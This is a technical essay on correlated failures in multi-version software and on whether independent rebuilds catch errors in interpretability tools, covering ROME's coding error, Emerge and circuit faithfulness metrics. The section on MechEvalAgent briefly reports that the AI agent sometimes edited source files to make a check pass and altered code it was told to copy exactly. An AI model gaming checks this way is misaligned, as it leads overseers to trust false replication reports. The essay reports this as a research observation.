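θ depends on the people and their methods as well as on the input. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore considered what happens if two teams have to work differently, for example in different programming languages or with different testing methods. Let θA(x) be the chance that a program written with method A fails on x, and θB(x) the same for method B. On a fixed input the two programs fail together with probability θA(x)θB(x), and the average over inputs is

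P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs written with different methods can fail together less often than independent programs would. Suppose method A leads to failures on 4 percent of one half of the inputs and never on the other half, while method B does the reverse. Each method has an average failure rate of 2 percent, so independent programs would fail together on 0.04 percent of inputs. Two A programs fail together on 0.08 percent of inputs, while an A program and a B program never fail together.

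Even if the covariance is positive, a mixed pair fails together no more often than an A pair and a B pair do on average, because (θA − θB)² is never negative. But it can still do worse than the better of those two pairs. Littlewood and colleagues warn that if B programs are much less reliable than A programs, they may fail so often on the inputs where A programs tend to fail that two A programs would be safer.

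Individual faults in different programs can be negatively correlated. Bishop describes two faults in the reactor programs from the Project on Diverse Software, both affecting a true-or-false value. One program's fault could only produce a wrong "true" and the other's only a wrong "false", so whenever one was wrong, the other was right. There is less evidence of negative correlation between whole programs. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call "rather a contrived one". Changing the programming language seems to make little difference. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, studied more than 2.5 million programs from an online programming competition and found that pairing programs in different languages (C, C++ or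 Pascal) gave only a modest extra benefit.

Using different methods can also make a majority vote worse. Suppose 3 percent of inputs are difficult, in three groups of 1 percent each. Programs written with method A always fail on groups 1 and 2, those with method B on groups 2 and 3, and those with method C on groups 1 and 3. Each program fails on 2 percent of inputs, but a vote among three programs, one from each method, fails on all 3 percent because two of the three are wrong in each group. Comparing the outputs would still expose the problem, since the third program is right and its output differs from the other two.

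### When the specification is wrong

The same model covers errors in the specification if "failure" means a wrong answer to the users' question, even when the code follows the specification. Wherever the specification is wrong, every program that follows it correctly fails, so θ = 1.

Suppose the specification is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, and coding errors make each version fail independently on 2 percent of the rest. The failure rates are

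- one version: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.98 percent
- a majority of three: 0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.02² − 2 × 0.02³) ≈ 1.12 percent
- a majority of five: about 1.01 percent

Three versions remove most of the coding failures, and further versions remove nearly all the rest, but no number of versions brings the failure rate below 1 percent. Eckhardt and Lee show that, in general, as the number of versions grows, the failure rate of the majority approaches the share of inputs on which θ is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. They also construct a case in which seven versions work best and adding more makes the system worse.

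Comparing the three versions instead of voting does not expose errors on the 1 percent of inputs where the specification is wrong, because all three give the same wrong answer there. The versions disagree on 0.99 × (1 − 0.98³ − 0.02³), or about 5.8 percent, of all inputs. If the programmers investigate every disagreement and correct the code, each version's failure rate falls from 2.98 to 1 percent. The versions then agree on every input, up from 94 percent, including the 1 percent they still get wrong.

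The example assumes that nobody makes a coding error where the specification is wrong. If somebody does, and the output can only be true or false, their version gives the right answer by accident and disagrees with the others. But an investigator who checks it against the specification will conclude that it is faulty and change it to match the wrong specification.

Many inputs lie between the extremes of a rare slip and a universal mistake. For three versions with a true-or-false output, the majority is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, and the versions disagree with probability 3θ(1 − θ):

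| θ | Majority is wrong | Versions disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 72% |
| 0.98 | 99.9% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

A specification gap might produce a value such as 0.6, if 60 percent of programmers misread an unclear sentence. Voting is then less reliable than trusting a single version, but three versions are quite likely to disagree, which draws attention to the sentence. In the table, versions disagree exactly as often on an input that 2 percent of programmers get wrong as on one that 98 percent get wrong, so one cannot tell from the rate of disagreement whether the majority is usually right.

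### Unrelated faults that show at the same time

"Difficulty" suggests that the cause lies in the programmers' minds, but θ can also vary because of the way a program combines its intermediate results. Bishop reports this effect from a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software. The investigators modified the programs so that they could switch individual faults on and off, and measured how often each pair of faults caused a failure on the same input. They then divided this rate by the rate expected under independence:

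D = P(both fail) / (P(a fails) × P(b fails))

D ranged from far below 1 to far above it. Mistakes in the requirements accounted for most of the high values. However, some groups of fault pairs had nearly identical high values of D and no apparent connection. The faults were different, involved little or no common input data, and caused failures at different rates.

An OR operation explained why programs with different errors failed together. Suppose two programs each signal a reactor shutdown if any one of several conditions is true. One sometimes gets the temperature condition wrong, and the other sometimes gets the pressure condition wrong. If some other condition is true, both correctly signal a shutdown, and neither error shows. If every condition is false, either error can cause a false alarm. Because both programs receive the same input, Bishop compares the OR to a shutter that opens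 in both at the same time, exposing their errors.

Let P₀ be the probability that all the conditions are really false, and suppose that when they are, the two programs make their errors independently with probabilities a and b. The programs then fail at rates aP₀ and bP₀, and fail together at a rate of abP₀. Dividing gives

D = abP₀ / (aP₀ × bP₀) = 1/P₀

If the shutter is open on one input in a hundred, the two programs fail together a hundred times as often as independence predicts. The error rates a and b cancel out of this ratio, which explains why such different faults had similar values of D. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is positive only while the shutter is open, so it varies even though the programmers made unrelated mistakes.

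AND operations, maximums, minimums and IF statements can hide errors in the same way. The missile program in the Knight–Leveson experiment contains many ORs, and Bishop's analysis suggests that masking alone could produce values of D between about 10 and 100. Masking cannot be the whole explanation, because some of those programmers made equivalent mistakes. NASA's sensor program offered little opportunity for masking, but its versions still failed together, mostly because of nearly identical faults. Bishop also found two dissimilar faults in the part that identifies broken sensors. Both were likely to cause failures when a sensor's status changed, so the failures came in bursts at the same times.

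Some interpretability tools have a similar structure. In Automatic Circuit Discovery, for example, a small error in measuring a connection's effect changes the diagram only if the true effect is close to the deletion threshold. Two implementations with unrelated small errors would therefore tend to go wrong on the same borderline connections. Comparing the measured effects as well as the finished diagrams would reveal errors that don't change the diagrams. Hatton and Roberts similarly compared the seismic packages after every operation.

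### Several versions or one good one?

Dependence reduces the value of extra versions but does not remove it. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) argued that several versions are more reliable than a single good one, and cost-effective in the long run, particularly where failures are expensive. Hatton compared writing three versions of ordinary quality and taking a vote with putting the same effort into one version using the best available methods. Hatton judged that the vote reduces failures more, even after allowing for dependence, and that its advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

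Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to use separately written programs. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing's reason was that separate development would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements. If Boeing was right, keeping programmers apart makes the errors that all versions share harder to catch. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) accepts that extra versions improve reliability but doubts that they improve it enough to justify the cost, and cites Lui Sha's 2001 argument that a fixed budget is almost always better spent on one reliable implementation.

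Hatton's case depends on an assumption about how the benefit of voting changes as programs improve. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, tested it on the Knight–Leveson data by removing the worst versions one at a time to simulate a better development process. With all 27 versions, a single version failed 19 times as often as a majority of three. The ratio dropped to 7 with the four worst versions removed, then rose unevenly to 92 with fifteen removed. This broadly supports Hatton, but the highest ratio is based on very few joint failures, since the published rates imply that just four of the million inputs made two of the remaining twelve versions fail together.

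The NASA data showed the opposite trend. Voting only halved the failure rate under the simulated conditions in which single versions failed least, but reduced it by factors of 64 and 12 in the two conditions in which they failed most. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and their own preliminary modelling showed that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve. They object to the claim that several versions are always the better investment, and the conflicting data are enough to support that objection.

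The more reliable two programs are, the further their shared failures can exceed the rate expected under independence. Two programs cannot fail together more often than one of them fails, so the excess is at most a factor of 1/E[θ]. This limit is 10 for programs that fail on a tenth of inputs and 10,000 for programs that fail on one input in 10,000. Van der Meulen's results fit this pattern. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, while pairing reliable ones reduced undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average. If each program fails on one input in 10,000, a hundredfold reduction means that the pair fails once in a million inputs, compared with once in 100 million under independence. These were small competition programs, so the exact factor may not apply elsewhere.

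The same data can support very different forecasts of how often two programs will fail together. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, paired each Virginia program from the Knight–Leveson experiment with each Irvine program. On average, the pairs failed together 30 times as often as independence predicts, but only 1/64 as often as a single program failed. For future programs that are 100 times as reliable, a pair would fail together about once in a billion inputs if the factor of 30 stayed the same, but about once in ten million if the factor of 64 did. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that would justify either assumption.

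### Why testing cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli (1991) explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* why running a system's versions for a long time can't establish whether they fail independently if the system must almost never fail. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million executions and run once per second. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600, or roughly one in 100 million. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli put the chance anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

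Tests can easily make versions look independent when they are not. In another of their examples, a single version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would share a failure about once in 10 billion hours, but in the example the true rate is once in 10 million. A team that tests the system for 100 years, or about 876,000 hours, has less than a 9 percent chance of seeing a shared failure. It will probably conclude that the versions are independent and underestimate the failure rate of the voted system by a factor of about 300.

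Shared failures add directly to the failure rate of the whole system, so engineers would have to show that shared failures are as rare as the system's target requires. That takes as much testing as measuring the system's reliability without assuming independence. According to Littlewood and colleagues, testers need about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a program fails on no more than one input in 1,000, and ten times as many for one in 10,000. A target of one in a billion requires billions of tests. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence where failures are fairly common, but no feasible experiment can confirm it where they are extremely rare.

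One way to avoid the problem is to make the second program very different from the first. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) considers pairing a conventional program with one so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults. Engineers can then estimate how likely the simple program is to be perfect, instead of trying to observe how often the two fail together.

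Interpretability tools do not have to meet aviation standards, so the length of testing is less of an obstacle for them than the lack of an oracle like Knight and Leveson's gold program. Without one, researchers cannot count shared failures, however many inputs they run.

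## Do rebuilds catch coding errors in interpretability tools?

Researchers can still ask whether a second implementation would have exposed individual errors that have already been found and explained. One well-documented case is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a program that changes a single fact stored in a language model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study where models store facts. GPT normally completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". If changing one weight matrix makes the model answer "Paris" and leaves its other knowledge intact, that is some evidence that the matrix holds the fact. The error was in the code that makes this edit, not in causal tracing, the separate technique that selects which layer to edit.

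### Two keys in one equation

ROME treats the chosen weight matrix W as a lookup table. An earlier step in the same layer turns the subject of the sentence into a vector called a key. Multiplying the key by W gives another vector, the value, which later layers use to produce the answer. To change the model's answer for the Space Needle's location to "Paris", the program first searches for a value v that produces that answer. It then changes W so that the key for the Space Needle produces v.

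The key for a subject varies somewhat with the text in front of it. ROME therefore puts several random snippets of text before the prompt, computes the key each time and takes the average, k. The published update is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is a fixed matrix that summarises the keys of ordinary text and helps protect other facts from the edit. Multiplying the new matrix Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a teaching page from the group behind ROME, also states the update with a single key.

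Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code computes a different formula. If b is the key for the bare prompt, with no text in front, the code computes

Ŵ = W + (v − Wb) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹b)

It uses b in two of the four places where the equation has k. This is an implementation error.

Multiplying the new matrix by b instead of k gives exactly v, so the faulty code makes the edit work on the bare prompt. People normally use that prompt to check whether an edit succeeded, and this check could not reveal the error.

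The damage comes from the denominator. If we leave out C and give both keys length 1, the denominator is the cosine of the angle between them. At 10 degrees it is 0.98, so the mix-up hardly matters, but at 89 degrees it is 0.017, and dividing by it makes the change to W nearly 60 times as large. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same irregularity and measured the real denominators. In the model GPT-2 XL, the denominators averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that wrecked the model.

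In nearly all the harmful cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single word at the very start of the prompt. The first token in a text has no earlier tokens before it, and in these two models its activations are very different from those of later tokens. Adding a snippet before the prompt moves the subject out of first place, so k and b end up far apart. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral add a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject is never first and the same faulty code does no harm in these cases. Someone who tested the code only on these newer models would have seen almost nothing wrong. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models broke down too.

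### How the error came to light

Gupta and colleagues compared the original code with a corrected version on 5,000 edits to GPT-J. They first made each edit to a fresh copy of the model, then made all 5,000 in succession to a single copy. They scored the results on the edited fact, paraphrases of it, and unrelated facts that should stay the same, and used the harmonic mean of the three as the overall score.

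| | Single edits, original code | Single edits, corrected | Successive edits, original code | Successive edits, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 99.92 | 99.74 | 62.43 | 97.92 |
| Paraphrases | 96.29 | 99.09 | 59.12 | 96.23 |
| Unrelated facts | 75.80 | 80.62 | 52.05 | 59.52 |
| Overall | 89.32 | 92.22 | 57.53 | 80.20 |

For single edits, the correction adds only about three points. Each single edit is made to a fresh copy of the model, so a few disastrous edits hardly affect the average over 5,000 copies. When edits are made in succession, one disastrous edit ruins the results of all later ones. On GPT-2 XL, the original code scored slightly higher on single edits, at 89.35 against 89.18. Gupta and colleagues also tried using the bare-prompt key in all four places. That version scored 91.42 on single edits to GPT-J and 75.64 on successive ones, so most of the damage came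 from mixing the two keys rather than choosing the wrong one.

Several groups had already noticed that a single edit could ruin a model, typically by making it repeat one word over and over. Yang and colleagues found that the worst single edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text, from 69 to about 26,000. Earlier researchers had mistaken a coding error for a limitation of ROME, concluding that the method could not edit certain facts without breaking the model.

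Gupta and colleagues noticed that the harmful edits changed the weights by unusually large amounts. They spent a long time looking for the reason in the mathematics of the method, and found it only when they compared the code with the equation. Yang and colleagues split the update into numerator and denominator, saw that the denominator was tiny in the harmful cases, and traced this to the two kinds of key. Neither group began by rebuilding ROME from its description.

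A rebuild could well have exposed the error earlier, since a programmer working from the equation would have no reason to use two keys. But much would have depended on what people compared. The two versions produce different weight changes for almost every fact, and very different ones when the subject comes first, so comparing the changes edit by edit would have made the problem obvious. Average scores would have differed by three points on GPT-J, which people could easily have blamed on the random snippets, and on GPT-2 XL the faulty code would have scored higher. A mistake such as never switching a head back on in the head scorer is easier to catch, because it changes every score after the first.

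Yang and colleagues found that the corrected code no longer breaks the model in the cases that used to be harmful, but most edits in those cases fail. Only 5 percent took effect in GPT-2 XL and 31 percent in GPT-J, compared with more than 90 percent of normal edits. The published equation ties the new value to the average key, and a bare prompt that starts with the subject has a very different key. The edits worked again once Yang and colleagues also put a random snippet in front of the test prompts. Two teams that both coded the equation correctly would have agreed with each other and failed on the same subjects. Comparing the code with the equation found the coding error but not this problem, which is in the equation.

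### Replicating thirty studies with an AI agent

It took two research groups and an obvious symptom to find ROME's error, and few interpretability studies get that much attention. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do such checking routinely. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on the coding agent Claude Code. It reads a study's plan, code and report, and runs the code. A fresh session then tries to reproduce the results with access to the plan and code but not the report, and a separate agent compares the new results with the reported ones. A difference of more than 5 percent counts as a failure. Because the fresh session can read the original code, this check falls between a rerun and an independent rebuild.

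Bai and colleagues applied the system to 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were published projects by human researchers, ten were attempts by an AI agent to replicate known results, and ten were an agent's answers to open questions. More than 90 percent had at least one reproducibility failure.

The problem is less serious than that number suggests. MechEvalAgent examined each study three times and counted a check as failed if it failed even once. The checks also covered crashes that the original agent later fixed, and redundant code, on which the system and the human experts agreed in only 30 to 40 percent of cases. Many failures came from missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape. These errors make the work harder to repeat, but they seldom produce a wrong number unnoticed, because the program stops.

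Human experts ran the same checks, one expert per study, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. The experts took 2.2 hours per study on average, while the system usually took less than half an hour for a study done by an agent and about an hour for one done by humans. The experts, three of the paper's authors, rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, so most of the 51 are probably real failures.

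If the humans and the system had missed failures independently, both would have missed about 15 more (20 × 51 / 67). The true number is likely to be higher because some failures are harder to detect than others, just as inputs vary in difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

One of the 51 shows how a replication can find a problem that a rerun would miss. An AI agent had studied how a model completes three-letter acronyms, such as turning "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". It reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit reproduced the full model. MechEvalAgent followed the stated procedure, used the whole dataset, and got 0.72 in all three of its runs. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. The human expert who reviewed the study noticed nothing wrong, and rerunning the original code would have given 0.66 every time.

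The error did not undermine the main finding, because the replicated number was better than the original and the two circuits overlapped. The results therefore gave no one a reason to look for it. ROME's error was discovered because models broke down, but most coding errors cause no such failure, so a routine comparison is more valuable for catching them.

MechEvalAgent also found that some code was missing. A project on erasing concepts from language models had reported experiments with probes (small classifiers trained on activations) and with attacks on the edited model, but its published code contained neither. Without the original code, researchers can only compare a rebuild with the numbers in the paper, and they can't trace a difference to its source.

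ROME was one of the ten human projects, but the faults Bai and colleagues describe do not include the mismatch between ROME's two keys. Running ROME's code on a few examples and getting the expected edits would not reveal the mismatch, for the same reason that ROME's users did not notice it.

When Bai and colleagues let the system see only the final report, or let it read the code but not run it, its agreement with the human experts fell from over 80 percent to about 45 percent. They also observed that the agent did not always follow its instructions. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to make a check pass, and it occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. This is especially dangerous in a replication because an agent that fixes a fault without saying so may then report that the study replicates.

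### When two versions of the same model differ

An interpretability tool with no errors can still give wrong results if the network it runs on differs slightly from the one its user has in mind. A published language model consists of a file of weights and a description of the calculations to perform with them. Different libraries implement these calculations separately. Most researchers treat the implementations in Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference, while those in vLLM run faster. Both should give the same outputs from the same weights.

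Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, built a program called Emerge to check whether they do. Comparing final outputs is unreliable, because legitimate rounding differences build up from layer to layer and can look like a fault, or hide one. Emerge works through the calculation step by step instead:

1. It records every operation that each version performs on a test input, along with the resulting numbers.
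2. It matches the inputs and weights, allowing for differences in storage. One library may store a matrix with its rows and columns swapped, for example.
3. Where two later steps give the same numbers, within a tolerance, it proposes a general rule that the two operations are equivalent.
4. It tests the rule by formal proof if possible and otherwise on random inputs. If the rule holds, it treats the two steps as one and moves on.
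5. If it can't connect the final outputs in this way, it reports the earliest step that it could not match.

Zhan and colleagues first tried Emerge on 13 bugs that developers had already found and fixed. It detected ten, and for six of them it identified the exact operation at fault. One was in vLLM's version of GPT-J, which encoded token positions incorrectly. Another was in a version of Google's Gemma model that used a slightly different formula for one of its functions. Such faults do not cause a crash, and the model may still write fluent text.

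Emerge then found eight previously unreported faults, and the developers confirmed all of them. Most involved optional settings that the code ignored or left out. For example, Qwen1 should adjust its attention when a text is longer than its normal limit. vLLM's version left out this adjustment, but the two versions would still agree on every short text.

Three of the eight faults involved a setting in GPT-2 and related models that controls how they scale their attention scores. Neither library applied the setting when using certain fast attention routines. If both sides of a comparison had left it out, their results would have agreed. Emerge detected the fault because Zhan and colleagues also ran the models in non-default configurations, and in one of those comparisons only one side had the scaling factor. One of the three faults was in Transformers, which shows that the reference can also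 be wrong. Like the "perfect" reactor programs in the Project on Diverse Software, it was trusted but was not correct on every input.

Emerge missed three of the 13 known bugs. Two were in parts of the code that the test inputs never reached, and the third occurred while the weights were being loaded, before the recorded calculation began. Any comparison of running programs will miss a fault that its inputs do not trigger.

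None of the eight faults was in an interpretability library, but such libraries run the same risk when they load a model into their own code. TransformerLens, for example, has long provided its own versions of common models, in which researchers can read and change every intermediate value under a standard name. There is good reason to do this, because a tool that attaches to an existing implementation, as the library nnsight does, depends on how someone else organised the code. In a forum comment, evan lloyd gives the example of ROME, which needs the result of a multiplication in the middle of a layer. That result is not the output of any separate component. In Llama and GPT-2, the tool can read it only because the next operation happens to be a separate component that takes the result as its input.

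Suppose a tool's own version of GPT-J had the same position error that vLLM's once had. Activation patching would then accurately measure the altered model, but the researcher would report the result as a finding about GPT-J. A second team that rebuilt the patching code would miss the error if it loaded the model through the same library. To catch it, the team would have to compare the library's activations with those of another implementation, preferably on long texts and unusual settings as well as short prompts.

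### Faults inherited through shared code

Better test inputs and a more careful comparison won't expose a faulty line that both versions of a tool contain. Two versions can easily share such a line in interpretability, where researchers build on each other's published code.

The open-source project index ecosyste.ms dates ROME's repository to 11 February 2022 (*Locating and editing factual associations in GPT (NeurIPS 2022)*). Gupta and colleagues published their correction in March 2024, so if the faulty formula was there from the start, it went uncorrected for about two years. The project was popular, with 120 forks by October 2024, and its front page invited users to report problems. That page, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, still doesn't mention the error.

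At least one widely used library, EasyEdit, had copied the mismatch. EasyEdit collects many editing methods in one package so that researchers can easily run and compare them. In its version of ROME, as in the original, the file *compute u* averages the key over the prompts with snippets in front, while the file *compute v* divides by a number calculated from the key of the bare prompt. The second file prints this number, under the label "Division Factor", every time somebody edits a fact. A user who compared these printouts could have seen the number collapse in the harmful cases.

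EasyEdit's maintainers extended the original code, which supports only GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, to Llama, Mistral, Qwen and several other models. Their work shows that a person can adapt much of a program without checking it against the equation. The extension may also have made the fault harder to notice, because the marker at the start of every Llama or Mistral text mostly prevents the collapse.

In April 2024, Akshat Gupta, in *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, told EasyEdit's maintainers that the original code did not match the paper and offered a corrected version. They agreed to include it. By June, EasyEdit's *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models* listed the correction as a separate method, r-ROME, next to ROME. Keeping both lets researchers reproduce older results, but a newcomer who wants the method from the famous paper will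 probably choose the one with the familiar name. In November 2024, EasyEdit's maintainers announced that they had fixed computational bugs in the code for ROME and its successor, MEMIT, and that the fixes had changed the results table of a published survey. It is unclear whether the mismatched keys were among these bugs. Either way, errors in one shared library had affected a survey that other researchers use to choose between methods.

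Other projects also draw on ROME's code. hiyouga (2023) acknowledges that the code of the editing library *FastEdit* owes much to ROME's. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built their program for *Orthogonal Representation Editing* on MEMIT and a later method called AlphaEdit, and their instructions for summarising results use the same command and folder names as ROME's did in 2022. This doesn't prove that either project contains the faulty formula, but it does mean that agreement between such programs is weak evidence that their shared code is correct.

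Forks and shared libraries hide errors in somewhat different ways. A correction to the original code reaches a fork only if the fork's owner hears of the problem and makes the same change. A shared library is easier to correct, since one fix reaches everyone who updates. But until then, all its users have the same error, even if they wrote the rest of their programs from scratch.

The second situation is easy to overlook when people call a rebuild independent. Two teams might each write the head scorer from its one-sentence description, without seeing the other's code, but both load GPT-2 through Transformers. Comparing their results would not catch an attention setting that Transformers ignores, because both would have the same error. With little effort, one team could use a different implementation of the model, or the teams could check the implementation separately. On the correct pairs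 that Zhan and colleagues tested, Emerge took between 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 and about six minutes for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters.

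## Do rebuilds reveal choices that a method's description leaves open?

Two teams can use the same model, make no coding errors and still get different results, because the description they work from leaves some decisions to them. Faithfulness scores for circuits are a well-studied example. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) wrote their own library for testing circuits and applied it to three circuits that other researchers had published. They varied the details of the test to find out how much a score depends on the circuit and how much on the test.

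### Six choices in one ablation

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Miller and colleagues list six decisions that define such an ablation:

| Choice | What the researcher decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | How finely to divide the network | Layers, heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder features |
| Component | What to interrupt | A part's whole output, one connection, or one path from input to output |
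| Value | What to put in its place | Zeros, random noise, average activity, or activity from another prompt |
| Token positions | Where in the text to do this | Everywhere, or only where the circuit is inactive |
| Direction | Which run to alter | Damage a normal run, or repair a damaged one |
| Set | What to ablate | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The options in the table allow 384 combinations, although some make little sense. Several of the choices change what the test measures. Replacing a head's whole output affects every later part of the network that receives it, while replacing one connection affects only one part. Researchers can damage the circuit in a normal run and judge it good if the behaviour disappears, or damage everything else and judge it good if the behaviour survives.

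Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, including the ROME paper and the one that introduced Automatic Circuit Discovery. No two made all six choices the same way. For example, Automatic Circuit Discovery patches single connections, while a 2023 study of how GPT-2 compares years patches paths, though their other five choices match. Even when a paper states its own procedure clearly, a second team that sets out to measure a circuit's "faithfulness" has to choose a test, because the word covers all of them.

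### From 87 percent to above 100 and below zero

The best known of the three circuits is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues, who published it in 2023, replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names and so gave no clue to the right answer. The circuit recovered 87 percent of the intact network's margin between the right and the wrong name.

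Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable settings. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Replacing activity with values from one other sentence instead of an average lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit is inactive, also lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, meaning the circuit alone gives the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full network does. Others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit gives the wrong name the advantage.

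The score also depended on minor details that few people would think to mention when they quote the result. It rose steadily with the number of sentences averaged, and it was higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first.

Some of these settings are better than others. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues argue that a test should match how the researcher specifies the circuit. The test that matches Wang and colleagues' description gave a median score well over 100 percent, which Miller and colleagues call concerning.

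There is often no right replacement value, because each option tests something different. Setting activity to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit passes only if it includes the parts that work out that a name comes next. Replacing activity with its average keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues make the same point using tiny networks whose mechanisms are known.

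Another of their examples shows how the choice of replacement activity can set the baseline. A circuit in the model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With average activity throughout the network, the model is right about a third of the time, which is chance. With activity from a prompt about an athlete who plays a different sport, it is never right, because the patch carries the wrong answer into the model. The circuit scored far lower under this second test. That doesn't refute the original study, which was meant to locate where the model recalls the sport rather than to find a complete circuit.

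### Averaging before or after taking percentages

Two teams can make the same six choices and still disagree about the arithmetic. Suppose a test has only two prompts, with these invented margins in logits:

| | Full network | Circuit alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

Two teams can both calculate "the average share of the margin that the circuit recovers" and get different results. One averages the margins and then divides, which gives 2.25/2.25, or 100 percent. The other works out the percentage for each prompt and then averages, which gives 187.5 percent.

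Wang and colleagues averaged the margins in favor of the right name across prompts, then computed a percentage. When Miller and colleagues instead computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the score for the name circuit was substantially higher. Prompts on which the full network barely prefers the right name have a large influence on the second method, because it divides by their margins, which are close to zero, and some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

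Averaging first avoids this but can hide a poor match. In the invented example, the circuit gets a perfect score even though it is too weak on one prompt and three times too strong on the other. Miller and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in the real circuit, which matches the full network on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

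The results from Miller and colleagues show that if rebuilders chose different settings where the description leaves them open, the disagreement would be hard to overlook. They do not show how often this would happen by accident, because Miller and colleagues varied the settings on purpose. A team that copied every setting from Wang and colleagues should get about 87 percent again, but would learn nothing about the scores that other settings would give.

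### Ghost gradients

A less formal description leaves more room for different readings. When researchers train a sparse autoencoder, many of its features can "die", meaning that they stop activating on any input. A dead feature does nothing useful, and it cannot recover by itself because the standard activation function passes no learning signal to a feature that is off. In January 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed a remedy called ghost gradients, or ghost grads. The researchers asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. Their recipe adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

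1. Run the autoencoder as usual and calculate the residual, the part of the activation that it failed to reconstruct.
2. Run "a second forward pass" with only the dead features, using an exponential function that always lets a learning signal through. A feature counts as dead if it has not activated for two million tokens.
3. Scale the output of the dead features to half the length of the residual.
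4. Calculate the squared error between this output and the residual.
5. Scale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the total.

The second step doesn't specify whether the second forward pass should include the decoder bias, a constant vector that an autoencoder adds to the sum of its active features to produce its output. *A note on ghost grads*, a short explanation by another researcher, calls adding the bias a mistake and reports it in "a couple of independent implementations".

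A one-dimensional example shows why this matters. Suppose the activation is 10, the decoder bias is 6 and the live features contribute 3. The reconstruction is 9 and the residual is 1. If the dead features have to match the residual alone, they learn to contribute 1. If the program adds the bias to their output again, the dead features have to contribute −5 to reach the same target (ignoring the scaling in the third step). The note's reading is clearly better, because Anthropic wrote that the dead features should help explain the residual. But a programmer who followed the second step literally could easily have added the bias, and two programmers who both did so would have agreed with each other.

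Anthropic's code didn't follow the recipe either. The February edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a bug that marked every feature as dead for the first part of training. When the researchers removed the bug, the training loss got worse. The recipe counts the time since a feature last activated, but doesn't define the count for a feature that has never activated. Anthropic did not say whether this gap caused the bug.

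Because of the bug, a program that correctly followed the January recipe would have trained less well than Anthropic's, and whoever wrote it would probably have looked for the fault in their own code.

A Google DeepMind team rebuilt the method and found ghost grads worse than resampling, an older remedy that periodically gives dead features new starting weights. Anthropic had found them at least as good. The team noticed that each dead feature receives a much larger correction when few features are dead than when many are. Multiplying this correction by the share of features that are dead made ghost grads competitive with resampling. After this change, the team no longer saw any benefit from treating all features as dead at the start. Anthropic's bug may therefore have helped because it spread the correction over every feature.

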